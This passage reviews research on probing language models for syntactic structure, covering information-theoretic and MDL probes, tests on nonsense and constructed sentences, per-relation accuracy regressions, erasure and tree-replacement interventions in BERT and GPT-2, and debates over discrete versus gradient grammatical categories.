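Pimentel and colleagues accept the premise and conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large, because it gives the best estimate. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds structure in the vectors. To test this approach, they trained deep networks as probes on multilingual BERT's vectors in 11 languages and compared BERT with fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. The table gives the uncertainty about an arc's label in four of the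 languages when the probe is given the vectors of the two words the arc connects.

| Language | Before seeing vectors | After fastText | After BERT | BERT's gain, share of total | BERT's gain, share of what fastText left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.48 bits | 1.00 | 0.45 | 12% | 55% |
| Korean | 4.17 bits | 0.76 | 0.40 | 9% | 47% |
| Urdu | 3.83 bits | 0.93 | 0.63 | 8% | 32% |
| Turkish | 3.95 bits | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1% | 4% |

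They emphasise that BERT adds at most 12% (in English) and infer that it encodes little more syntax than a simple baseline. BERT's contribution looks larger in the last column, which is derived from their figures. Fixed vectors are enough to predict most labels, because words such as articles nearly always have the same one, but BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains in English.

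BERT's vectors left slightly more uncertainty about a word's part of speech than fastText's did in six of the 11 languages. In theory this is impossible, because a contextual vector also identifies its word. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes had too little training data to extract everything the vectors contain. The experiment thus measured how easily a probe can extract information, although they designed it to measure the total amount. They acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract and recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

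### Measuring how easy the answer is to extract

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) answer the argument in *Conditional probing* with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and decrypted versions carry the same mutual information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted one. Decryption makes information usable without adding any, and BERT may do the same for syntax. They conclude that the aim of probing was never to estimate mutual information.

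One way to measure ease is to count the bits needed to communicate the answers. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the vectors and their correct labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it gives the correct label $y_i$ a probability $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ based on the vector $x_i$, the cost is

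$$-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

A label with a probability of one half takes 1 bit to send, and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.01 bits. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it, which penalises a complicated probe.

Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways. The variational code includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and weights that need little precision take few bits. With the online code, Alice doesn't send any weights. She sends a small first batch of labels without a probe, she and Bob train the same probe on that batch, and she uses it to send the next batch. They repeat this with larger and larger batches.

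Suppose there are 1,000 words and four equally likely tags, so encoding each tag takes 2 bits without a probe. The first 100 tags take 200 bits. If a probe trained on those tags gives each correct tag a probability of one half, the other 900 need 1 bit each, for a total of 1,100 bits. If the probe learns nothing from the first 100, the total could be as high as 2,000. The code is shorter when the vectors have a clear pattern, because the probe can learn it from fewer tags.

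The results below are for a network with two hidden layers on ELMo's vectors. Code lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take almost twice as many bits. At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long. The variational code shows the same pattern. Voita and Titov found that code length was stable across ten probe settings, so researchers don't have to search for a probe size that gives sensible results. This comparison covers only parts of speech, but it supports the claim that ELMo's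 vectors make a grammatical property easy to predict, which accuracy can't do.

Conditional probing measures what the vectors add to a baseline. The usual method trains one probe on the vectors and another on the baseline, then subtracts the baseline's score from the vectors' score. Suppose the baseline is the word's identity, which settles the part of speech for 90 words out of 100, and the vectors contain only the information needed for the other 10. The vectors would score 10 and the baseline 90, a difference of −80, even though the vectors supply information that the baseline lacks. In conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues give one probe both inputs. It then gets all 100 words right, 10 more than the baseline alone, and those 10 are the vectors' contribution.

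They ground this in a theory of usable information, which replaces the uncertainty $H(T\mid R)$ with the uncertainty that the best probe of a chosen type leaves:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\bigl[-\log f[R](T)\bigr].$$

$\mathcal V$ is the set of probes allowed, for example all linear ones, and $f[R](T)$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives the correct answer. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary uncertainty again, and Pimentel and colleagues' argument applies. With a smaller set, a network can increase the usable information by rearranging what it received. Choosing $\mathcal V$ amounts to a hypothesis about how the vectors encode the property, and Hewitt and Manning justified using a linear map this way.

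Conditional probing also changes how layers compare. For the label of a word's incoming arc, ELMo's first layer beat its second by 0.18 bits with the usual subtraction, but by 0.13 bits when the probe also had the layer 0 vectors. In RoBERTa, the differences between layers on arc labels also shrank, and part-of-speech information that isn't in layer 0 lasted into much deeper layers than the usual method suggests. Some of the apparent loss of syntax in upper layers is therefore a loss of word identity. The experiments cover labels rather than whole trees, so they don't show whether UUAS would peak at a different layer.

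### Sentences without meaning

Vectors could make trees easy to predict without encoding grammar itself. In "The cats in cities chase the mice", the meanings of the words are almost enough to determine who chases whom. Researchers separate grammar from meaning by testing probes on sentences that have one but not the other.

Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" uses invented words in ordinary English grammar. In a similar sentence, such as "The blons in fribes dasp the snules", the articles, the preposition and the endings still indicate the structure. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* uses sentences like this to test probes trained on normal ones. The probes' scores fell, although most remained above the baselines. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a probe's performance can be misleading.

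The drop suggests that probes use clues from meaning when these are available. The vectors may still contain grammar apart from meaning. A tokenizer cuts an invented word into unfamiliar pieces, and the network may produce vectors for them unlike those the probe was trained on, which could also contribute to the drop.

Nonce sentences avoid this problem by combining real words in ways that make no sense. Arps and colleagues retrained their phrase-structure probe on such sentences, so it couldn't depend on sensible meanings, and RoBERTa still kept most of its lead over a random network. The results of the two kinds of test are therefore compatible, because a probe trained on ordinary text may learn to use meaning even when the vectors contain structure that another probe can find without it.

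In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón and colleagues instead measured each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it. A probe that relied on familiar word combinations should do worse on surprising words, but surprisal had little effect on the accuracy of the structural and polar probes. Diego-Simón and colleagues expect probes to handle nonsense better than long or deeply nested sentences. However, a surprising word in ordinary web text usually still makes sense, so the surprisal result is weaker evidence than a test on nonsense.

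### Sentences that separate distance from depth

In ordinary text, words deep in the tree tend to occur in long sentences with many nouns, which makes it hard to tell what causes a probe's errors. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore generated sentences in which these factors vary separately, with one to three levels of nesting. They trained the probes on ordinary web text, then checked whether the probes linked subjects to their verbs in the generated sentences.

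| Construction | Example | Distance between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Grows without adding a noun |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Grows with each added noun |
| Centre-embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Large for the outer pair, adjacent for the inner pair |
| Right-branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Always adjacent |

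The probes lost about 40 points at a distance of three words on the sentences with adverbs, which contain no competing noun. Distance alone therefore lowers their scores, and the probes are strongly biased towards words that are close together.

The depth of a clause also affects probe accuracy. In right-branching sentences, every subject is next to its verb, but accuracy still declined in the embedded clauses and was lowest in the middle ones. The researchers compare this to human memory for lists, in which the first and last items are easiest to recall. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are always adjacent, but the probes were less accurate on that pair when more clauses surrounded it.

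When depth and distance conflict, distance affects the probes' accuracy more. In centre-embedded sentences, the probes found the inner pairs more often than the outer ones, even though the inner pairs are deeper. On ordinary text, accuracy fell with both distance and depth, and for heads ten levels down the probes did no better than raw distances between the models' vectors.

The polar probe can also mistakenly link a verb to a noun that isn't its subject. If it links "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat" in "The mouse by the cat moves", the tree can't include the correct link between the nouns, because that would create a loop. The probe also recovers the link between "by" and "cat" less accurately. These errors were less severe in BERT-large, which reads in both directions, and more frequent when the verb had the wrong form, as in "The mouse by the cat move".

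People also make more errors when another noun interferes, especially in ungrammatical sentences, but they can usually find the subject despite a single prepositional phrase. When both nouns are singular, a language model becomes more confident about the correct verb form, while the probe becomes more likely to choose the wrong noun. The model's prediction can therefore be right when the probe's tree is wrong. Determining whether models use such trees at all requires causal tests.

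Despite these errors, the probes recovered far more links than a baseline that uses only the words' positions, so proximity can't fully explain their success. But most links in ordinary text are short, so a score on such text is weak evidence of whether a probe could find the same relation between distant words.

### Accuracy for each relation

Vigneaux and colleagues studied the same question using the structural probe's score for each of the 42 relations in their treebank. A relation's score is the share of its arcs that the probe recovers.

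In BERT-base, the probe does best on relations that involve a small, fixed set of words, such as set phrases ("as well as"), passive auxiliaries and the "there" of "there is". Links between adjectives and their nouns are in the upper middle range. The probe does less well on links between coordinated words and between a noun and the verb of its relative clause. It does worst on adverbial clauses and loosely attached clauses, as in "I learned my lesson: don't forget to set the timer". It does better on objects than on subjects.

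The distance between linked words explains this ranking better than the frequency of the relation does. For set phrases, at least 90% of arcs join neighbouring words. The same share falls within 4 positions for objects, 7 for subjects and 17 for adverbial clauses. Passive auxiliaries, relative clauses and adverbial clauses occur about equally often in the development section (286, 290 and 293 arcs), yet they rank near the top, in the middle and at the bottom.

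On average, the probe's accuracy falls steeply over the first few positions and then levels off, roughly in line with the logarithm of the distance. Some relations, including negation and auxiliaries, follow this curve almost perfectly, while others don't follow it at all. For example, the probe recovers clausal complements, such as the link from "think" to "needs" in "I think he needs cookies", about equally well at short and long distances. These links cover the widest range of distances of any relation, so this is some of the best evidence in the study that the probe doesn't merely detect proximity.

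### The diversity of heads

Distance isn't the only factor. Vigneaux and colleagues suspected that a relation is harder to find if its heads are very different from one another. Ordinary entropy measures how varied the heads are, but treats "chase" and "hunt" as no more alike than "chase" and "city". They therefore used similarity-aware entropy, a measure from ecology:

$$H^{\text{sim}}=-\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y).$$

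Here $p(x)$ is the share of the relation's arcs that have the word $x$ as the head, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of the words $x$ and $y$, from 0 to 1. The similarity is calculated from the angle between the words' fastText vectors, with negative values counted as 0.

If a relation has only two heads, each in half of the arcs, its ordinary entropy is 1 bit whatever the words are. If the heads are "chase" and "hunt", with an invented similarity of 0.9, the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 for either word, and the similarity-aware entropy is 0.07 bits. If they are "chase" and "city", with a similarity of 0, the inner sum is 0.5 and the similarity-aware entropy is 1 bit.

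A regression then predicted each relation's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, from three quantities. With $\delta$ for the linear distance between head and dependent, the result for BERT-base is

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.045-0.082\,H^{\text{sim}}-0.252\,\text{mean}(\log\delta)+0.163\,\text{sd}(\log\delta).$$

A relation that always joins neighbours and always has the same head would have zero for all three quantities, so its predicted accuracy is about 100%. Each additional bit of diversity among the heads lowers the prediction by 8 points. Doubling all the distances lowers it by about 17 points, if the logarithms are natural. A wider spread of distances (sd) raises the prediction because, for the same mean, it tends to go with more short arcs. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

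Together, these quantities explain 73.6% of the variation between relations ($R^2=0.736$). Relations with fewer arcs count for less in the regression because their scores are less reliable. The pattern holds in four other models, including GPT-J-6B.

| Model | UUAS | $R^2$ | Diversity of heads | Mean log distance | Spread of log distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.5 | 0.736 | −0.082 | −0.252 | +0.163 |
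| DeBERTa-v3-base | 78.8 | 0.609 | −0.067 | −0.226 | +0.186 |
| ModernBERT-base | 76.2 | 0.700 | −0.056 | −0.216 | +0.103 |
| GPT-2-base | 77.6 | 0.744 | −0.076 | −0.218 | +0.143 |
| GPT-J-6B | 78.3 | 0.746 | −0.069 | −0.193 | +0.125 |

Only the spread in ModernBERT falls short of statistical significance. Replacing the fastText similarities with similarities from BERT's own vectors barely changed the BERT-base results.

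### A model trained on shuffled text

Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words in random order, to check whether the pattern comes from the treebank or from their scoring method. The structural probe's UUAS never exceeded 9.3%. The regression explained only 19.5% of the variation between relations, the effect of distance almost vanished, and the other two effects changed sign. Set phrases dropped from the top of the ranking to near the bottom. The researchers suggest that normal models may learn such relations by detecting fixed word sequences.

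The control is less informative than it looks, because 9.3% is about what random trees would score. In a sentence of $n$ words, a random tree contains any given pair with probability $2/n$, so it gets just under two arcs right on average, however long the sentence is. The development section has about 20 arcs per sentence, so random trees would be expected to score between 9% and 10%. If the probe recovers nothing, it has no successes that distance or diversity could explain.

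The low score is also puzzling because Hewitt and Manning's probe reached 26.8% on ELMo0, which has no information about word order or context either. Something other than the missing word order may have contributed to the failure. The control shows that the treebank and the scoring method don't produce the pattern by themselves, but it can't show how much of a normal model's success comes from word order and how much from grammar.

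### Diversity as a limit on abstraction

Grammatical relations are useful to linguists because they are abstract. "Mice" is the object in "chase the mice" and "offer" is the object in "consider the offer", even though the two verbs have little in common. If vectors encoded relations this abstractly, the diversity of the heads shouldn't matter, so Vigneaux and colleagues interpret its negative effect as a measure of the limits of abstraction in language models, "or at least difficulties". They conjecture that it is harder for attention to connect dependents to their heads when the heads lie in many different directions.

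The effect could also come from the probe. It has to fit all relations with one linear map, and varied heads may make that harder even if the network handles them easily. An effect of distance doesn't imply a lack of grammar either, since people also find dependencies between distant words harder to process. Vigneaux and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't connected the probe's performance to the computations inside the models.

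They trained only one probe at each point in each network, so they don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs or between ways of dividing the corpus. All the data are also in English, which has strict word order. They suggest testing languages with freer word order, where distance may matter less and the balance between distance and diversity may differ.

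## Whether the model uses the structure that a probe finds

A network's vectors could contain a sentence's tree without the network using it, and a probe can show only that the tree is present. A stronger claim is that the tree affects vectors the network computes later. For example, replacing the vector for "expect" with one for "think" changed the distances the probe measured between the words that followed. The strongest claim is that the output depends on the tree, so that changing the tree in the vectors would change the word the model predicts.

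To test the strongest claim, that the model uses the structure a probe finds, researchers keep the sentence the same, change the vectors partway through the network and compare the model's predictions with and without the change. They can either erase a grammatical property from the vectors or replace the tree that the vectors encode with another.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical properties from the final vectors of BERT-base and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. To erase a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear classifier to predict it from the vectors, then removed the directions that the classifier relied on. If the classifier tells nouns from verbs by the first number of each vector, for example, removing that direction turns (3, 1, 2) into (0, 1, 2). Another classifier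 might still succeed with the second number, so they repeated both steps until a new classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

Removing directions also destroys unrelated information, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT correctly predicted about 94% of the words it could see and about 57% of the words that were hidden, as in its training.

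| Property | Visible words, property erased | Visible words, random directions | Hidden words, property erased | Hidden words, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 7.1% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 12.3% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 61.9% | 89.7% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Named entities | 83.1% | 92.6% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Phrase beginnings | 94.2% | 93.8% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
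| Phrase ends | 94.3% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

The results for part of speech are convincing. When BERT predicted hidden words, erasing part of speech (divided into 12 classes) lowered its accuracy by 24 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 2. The drop was largest for function words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. After the erasure, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "final" instead of "a", in some sentences.

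Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels are important for predicting words, but their evidence for this is weak. With visible words, they had to remove 738 of the 768 directions, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. With hidden words, the count reached 820, more than the number of directions in a vector, so nothing useful remained after either the targeted or the random removal. When they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step, accuracy on hidden words recovered only to 20%, so the procedure had erased far more than the labels.

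By contrast, erasing information about phrase beginnings from BERT's final layer made almost no difference to its predictions of hidden words, even though a linear probe had identified phrase beginnings with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Among the other layers, erasing this information harmed predictions most around layers 5 to 7, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses it before the final layer.

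Later layers can also restore what the procedure erases. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points for visible words. The procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. The network may therefore use a property even if erasing it has no effect.

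### Replacing one tree with another

Erasure can show that a property matters, but not whether the network uses it in the way a grammar would. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, therefore took sentences with two possible trees and moved the vectors from one tree towards the other. One of their sentences is "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". With "was", only the dog is falling. With "were", the woman saw that both of them were falling. Under the UD rules, the trees differ in these distances, among others:

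| Pair of words | Tree for "was" | Tree for "were" |
|---|---|---|
| boy, dog | 3 | 1 |
| boy, falling | 2 | 1 |
| dog, falling | 1 | 2 |

The researchers trained distance and depth probes in the usual way and then froze them. To change the tree, they adjusted the word vectors at one layer in small steps:

$$z \leftarrow z-\eta\,\nabla_z L\bigl(p(z),t\bigr).$$

In this formula, $z$ is the set of vectors, $p(z)$ is the probe's output, $t$ is the desired tree, $L$ is the probe's error and $\eta$ is the step size. If $t$ is the tree for "were", the steps bring "boy" and "dog" closer together in the probe's space and move "dog" away from "falling". BERT's remaining layers then process the altered vectors. If BERT uses the tree to predict the verb, "were" should become more likely.

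On 243 sentences of this form, moving the vectors towards the plural tree significantly raised the probability of plural verbs at layers 6 to 14 of BERT-large, among others, when the distance probe had three layers instead of one linear map. The linear distance probe had a weaker effect, and the depth probe had no consistent effect.

Tucker and colleagues also tested a BERT model further trained to answer questions, with examples such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" The probes recovered trees from its vectors accurately, but changing the trees didn't consistently change its answers. The researchers took this as a sign, though not proof, that the model doesn't use the structure.

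### A null result that later work reversed

The question-answering model did turn out to respond to its trees. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) suspected that networks store the same syntactic information more than once. Suppose the first and second numbers of a vector both encode which tree is correct. If the probe reads only the second and the network's later layers use only the first, changing the second will alter the probe's tree but not the model's answer.

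They estimated how much information each half of a vector contains about a word's depth in the tree. In the question-answering model, the halves contained 2.7 and 2.8 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), while the whole vector contained 2.8. The two halves must therefore contain largely the same information about depth.

They hid a random selection of each vector's numbers while training the probe, which forces it to use every copy. When they altered vectors with these "dropout probes", the question-answering model's answers shifted in the expected direction on three sets of ambiguous sentences. The effect was largest for questions such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Dropout made the probes worse at recovering trees, so the probe that recovers trees best isn't necessarily the best one for an intervention.

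Tucker and colleagues then used the method to correct mistakes. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green", the keys must be green because the verb is plural. Moving the vectors at layer 4 towards the correct tree improved the model's answers to questions about such sentences. This is better evidence that the model uses the structure than a changed answer about an ambiguous sentence, because the model's answers became more accurate.

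Two other versions of BERT, which predict whether one sentence follows from another, showed no effect even with dropout probes. Both predicted "follows" for every ambiguous example, whatever the tree, and the changes never moved more than 1% of the probability. A second test used pairs such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". One version already classified 99% of them correctly, so the correct trees could hardly have helped it. The other always predicted "follows" and was right half the time. Its failure to improve is more informative because it had many errors to correct.

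### Sentences that GPT-2 has only half read

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so a later word can't change an earlier word's vector, even when it reveals the structure. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) studied sentence beginnings such as "Even though the band left the party". The sentence could continue with "I stayed", which makes "the party" the object of "left", or with "went on", which makes it the subject of "went".

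The structural probe at first links "party" to "left". When "went" arrives, its GPT-2 vector is closer to the vector for "party" than the vector for "left" is. The minimum spanning tree now connects "party" to "went" instead of to "left", although the vectors for "left" and "party" haven't changed.

To test whether this kind of structure affects predictions, Eisape and colleagues used probes modelled on a parser that builds a tree word by word. The parser keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step it either links the top two, in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word. For "Even though the band left the party", the two readings first differ in whether the parser links "left" and "party". The researchers altered GPT-2's vectors to favour one option, then measured the probability of each continuation.

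In the smallest GPT-2, altering layer 2 in favour of the reading with "the party" as a subject made the matching continuations about eight times as likely on average. The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be a factor of 20. Eisape and colleagues describe their effects as "small in absolute terms". An eightfold increase could, for example, raise a continuation's probability from 0.1% to 0.8%.

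Only one of the three probes had the expected effect. It used a small neural network to choose each parsing step based on the vectors of the two words at the top of the stack. A second probe based the same choice on Hewitt and Manning's distances and depths, and a third used no stack. GPT-2's predictions therefore seem to depend on something that tracks how "party" attaches, but the experiment gives no evidence that they depend on distances between vectors.

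### Other explanations for a changed prediction

In these experiments, changing a vector to alter the probe's tree also altered the model's output. This doesn't establish that the model uses a whole tree. In the example with the boy and the dog, one tree always goes with a singular verb and the other with a plural verb. The probe's directions could overlap with a simple signal to expect a plural verb, and the intervention would then strengthen that signal.

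A sentence such as "The women saw the boys and the dogs ___ falling" would be a useful control, because both of its trees require "were". If changing the tree still shifted probability between "was" and "were", the intervention would be affecting number directly. Eisape and colleagues included a related check, using continuations that fit both readings or neither. They report that the effects on these continuations were harder to interpret than the effects on continuations that fit only one reading.

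The altered vectors may also be unlike any that the network produces on its own. Tucker and colleagues suspect this is why the strongest changes made with their highest-dropout probes gave less improvement on the questions about keys and cabinets. A small change that produces the predicted answer is therefore more convincing than a large one.

### Probe scores and grammatical choices in 32 models

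If probes measure the structure that models rely on, models whose trees can be recovered more accurately by a probe should also be better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tests this in 32 models with up to eight billion parameters, using BLiMP's 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the model should give "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" a higher probability than the same sentence with "aggravates".

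The researchers trained three syntactic probes: the structural probe, Limisiewicz and Mareček's version with rotated axes, and one that predicts each word's head. For each probe, they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's BLiMP accuracy from the probe's score on the grammatical sentences. A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose probe scores 10 points higher should have a BLiMP accuracy about 1.3 points higher. The p-values for individual phenomena are corrected for testing 13 of them.

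| Sentence pairs | Structural probe: slope | p | Adjusted $R^2$ | Head probe: slope | p | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Reflexives ("themselves" or "herself") | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 | 0.102 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 | −0.205 | 1.0 | 0.041 |
| Question words and their verbs | −0.028 | 1.0 | −0.033 | −0.125 | 1.0 | −0.028 |

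Only the results for reflexives are significant, with the structural probe and its rotated version. The researchers don't trust even these, because a control probe without any syntax did equally well on other tests. The control probe predicted how similar two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older system with one fixed vector per word. Its score was significantly related to accuracy on irregular word forms (p = 0.009). When they trained it on the layers that suited the head probe, its score was also related to accuracy on BLiMP as a whole (p = 0.031), unlike that of any syntactic probe.

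The researchers also looked at single sentences. To choose "aggravate", a model should need the link between "prints" and the verb. In four difficult sets of pairs, they checked whether the structural probe found the relevant link in the sentences where the model chose correctly. In three of the sets, the two results agreed in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models, about as often as two coin tosses would. Only eight of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher UUAS on the sentences they judged correctly.

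### Where the mismatch comes from

The choice of UD explains part of the mismatch. In "have alarmed", the verb that agrees with the subject is "have", but UD attaches the subject to "alarmed". For the two agreement sets in the single-sentence test, the researchers could keep only 236 and 345 of the 1,000 pairs, because UD had no arc between the subject and the agreeing verb in the others. SUD would attach the subject to "have", so probes trained on SUD trees would be worth testing. But the mismatch also appeared in the single-sentence test, which used only pairs where UD has the right arc.

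A model can prefer the right sentence in BLiMP for reasons other than its structure, such as familiar word combinations. Graichen and colleagues also caution that the benchmark weights easy and difficult cases equally. But they found that models rank in much the same order from one phenomenon to the next, which would be unlikely if the scores were mostly noise.

The probes are the more likely source of most of the mismatch. Earlier tests showed that the probes are biased towards nearby words and often link a verb to the wrong noun, even when the model gives the correct verb form a much higher probability. Better links for articles and compounds could also raise a model's UUAS by several points without any improvement in agreement.

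The overall regression can't rule out a moderate relation either. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant. Several models also belong to the same families, such as the four sizes of GPT-2, so the 32 models provide less independent evidence than 32 unrelated ones would.

The study included no interventions, and its results are compatible with Tucker and colleagues' findings. It compared models to test whether differences in probe scores correlate with differences in grammatical accuracy. All 32 models could use syntactic structure and still differ in accuracy for other reasons, such as how well they handle rare words. The results are strongest as evidence against using UUAS to rank models by grammatical ability.

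### Starting from the network's own parts

All of these experiments start with a linguist's tree, but other researchers start with parts of the network and try to find out what they do. Graichen and colleagues describe one example, in which Ferrando and Costa-Jussà (2024) identified a mechanism for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B that works in both English and Spanish. When they shifted the relevant activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones, the predicted verb changed number. The experiment therefore showed that the output depends on this mechanism, without using a complete tree.

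Sparse autoencoders offer a more general way to find such parts. They learn a large set of directions, called features, and rewrite each vector as the sum of a few of them. Researchers can then check which words activate a feature and what happens when they change that feature. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) use this method to argue that language models share representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies the method to sentences that a model reads word by word. It also trains Eisape and colleagues' best probe on Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters.

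A feature has one value for each word, so it is more like a grammatical label than an arc or a phrase. A feature for plural nouns would help a model choose "chase" over "chases" but wouldn't show which noun belongs to which verb. A feature for objects would resemble the label that DepProbe reads from a single word, but it wouldn't identify that word's head. A feature active on both words of "the mice" could mark them as a phrase but wouldn't give the phrase's place in a larger tree. Changing such a feature can show that the model uses the distinction it marks, but is unlikely to show whether the model's grammar is closer to dependencies or to phrases.

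Tree-like structure also occurs outside language, and work on H-probes (2026) uses causal tests to examine subspaces that encode hierarchy in non-linguistic tasks.

### How much of the evidence is causal

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles, up to July 2025, and found that 81% used only observational methods, without intervening on the model. Among 140 studies of networks' internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, close to the 85% for studies with probes. Both figures rely on the original authors' assessments. The studies of mechanisms used more than 80 methods, and Graichen and colleagues found their results too varied to combine into an account of how the mechanisms work.

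They did find that probing results across the literature do not match how models behave. Models perform much better on some grammatical phenomena than on others, but the share of probing studies that report success hardly varies between phenomena. Like *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, they conclude that a successful probe is not by itself a reliable measure of how a model uses syntax.

The interventions on trees by Tucker and colleagues and by Eisape and colleagues all used English sentences and either BERT or GPT-2.

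## Discrete grammatical categories and continuous vectors

Probes and interventions both rely on the assumption that word vectors can contain something like a tree. One objection is that they can't, because trees are discrete and vectors are continuous. In a dependency tree, "cats" either depends on "chase" or it doesn't, whereas the vector for "cats" can change by arbitrarily small amounts. If this objection is right, a formalism such as UD is only the linguist's notation, and a probe merely forces the vectors to fit it.

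Even if grammar were discrete and embeddings varied continuously, it wouldn't follow that embeddings can't contain a grammatical formalism. Both premises of the argument also need qualifying.

### Words between categories

Linguists chose a discrete notation deliberately. Martin Joos wrote in 1950 that all continuities are "shoved outside of linguistics in one direction or the other". Manning (2002), in *Probabilistic Syntax*, quotes this remark and argues that the choice has costs. (He is the Manning who later developed the structural probe with Hewitt.)

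One of Manning's examples is the verb "regard". A well-known grammar from 1994 allows "We regard Kim as an acceptable candidate" but not "We regard Kim to be an acceptable candidate". He found the forbidden pattern in the *New York Times*, for instance in "neither physicians nor patients regard expense to be a consideration". He also counted six patterns in 300 uses of the verb. More than three quarters of the uses had "as" and a noun phrase, while the forbidden patterns were very rare.

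The grammar's line between good and bad English fell at a frequency of about 1 in 100. A cutoff of 1 in 10 would make only two of the six patterns grammatical, and a cutoff of 1 in 1,000 would include all six. Manning warns that his sample is too small to measure the frequency of rare patterns accurately, but it is large enough to show that the cutoff is fairly arbitrary.

Word classes can be graded too. In the 1970s, linguists following John Ross described series of forms that lead from one category to another, and called such a series a "squish". Here is a small one between verb and noun:

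| Form | Takes a possessor | Takes an adjective | Has a plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is **chasing** the mice | no | no | no |
| The cat's **chasing** the mice woke us | yes | no | no |
| The cat's noisy **chasing** of the mice woke us | yes | yes | no |
| The cat's noisy **chase** woke us | yes | yes | yes |

Any form that has one of these properties also has all the properties to its left. The forms differ in how many noun-like properties they have, and *Gradience* (2026) explains that any division of such a set into two categories is arbitrary.

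Words also change category over time. "Following" is a verb form in "the cat is following the mice" and a preposition in "following his ordination, he went to Rome". Manning reports that the prepositional use existed by 1851 but became much more common after 1950. "During" was once a verb form too but is now only a preposition. Denison, who studies the history of English, discusses "fun" and "key", nouns that have become adjectives for many speakers.

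### How a discrete grammar can produce graded judgements

Defenders of discrete grammar can accept these observations. If seven out of ten speakers have a grammar that allows a sentence and the other three have one that forbids it, the average judgement is 0.7, even though no speaker's grammar is graded. Tiredness and limited memory also affect how people judge and produce sentences. *Pushing the boundaries of word classes* records the view that graded judgements, even a single speaker's, are "merely" a matter of performance, meaning the use of a grammar rather than the grammar itself.

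Uncertainty about a word's category differs from an intermediate category. In "expert help", nothing shows whether "expert" is a noun, as in "forensic experts", or an adjective, as in "not very expert". A discrete grammar can list the word under both categories and leave the choice open. It can also describe the squish exactly, because every entry in the table is a yes or a no, but it needs three separate features to do so rather than a single division into nouns and verbs.

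Manning replies that many preferences belong in the grammar because they concern how speakers use their language's resources. English speakers rarely begin a sentence with a clause such as "That the company will meet its forecasts", and neither world knowledge nor tiredness explains why. But his model of "regard" assigns probabilities to six discrete patterns, which is compatible with discrete structure. He makes a stronger claim about words like "following", where he thinks the hidden structure of syntax "defies discrete classification".

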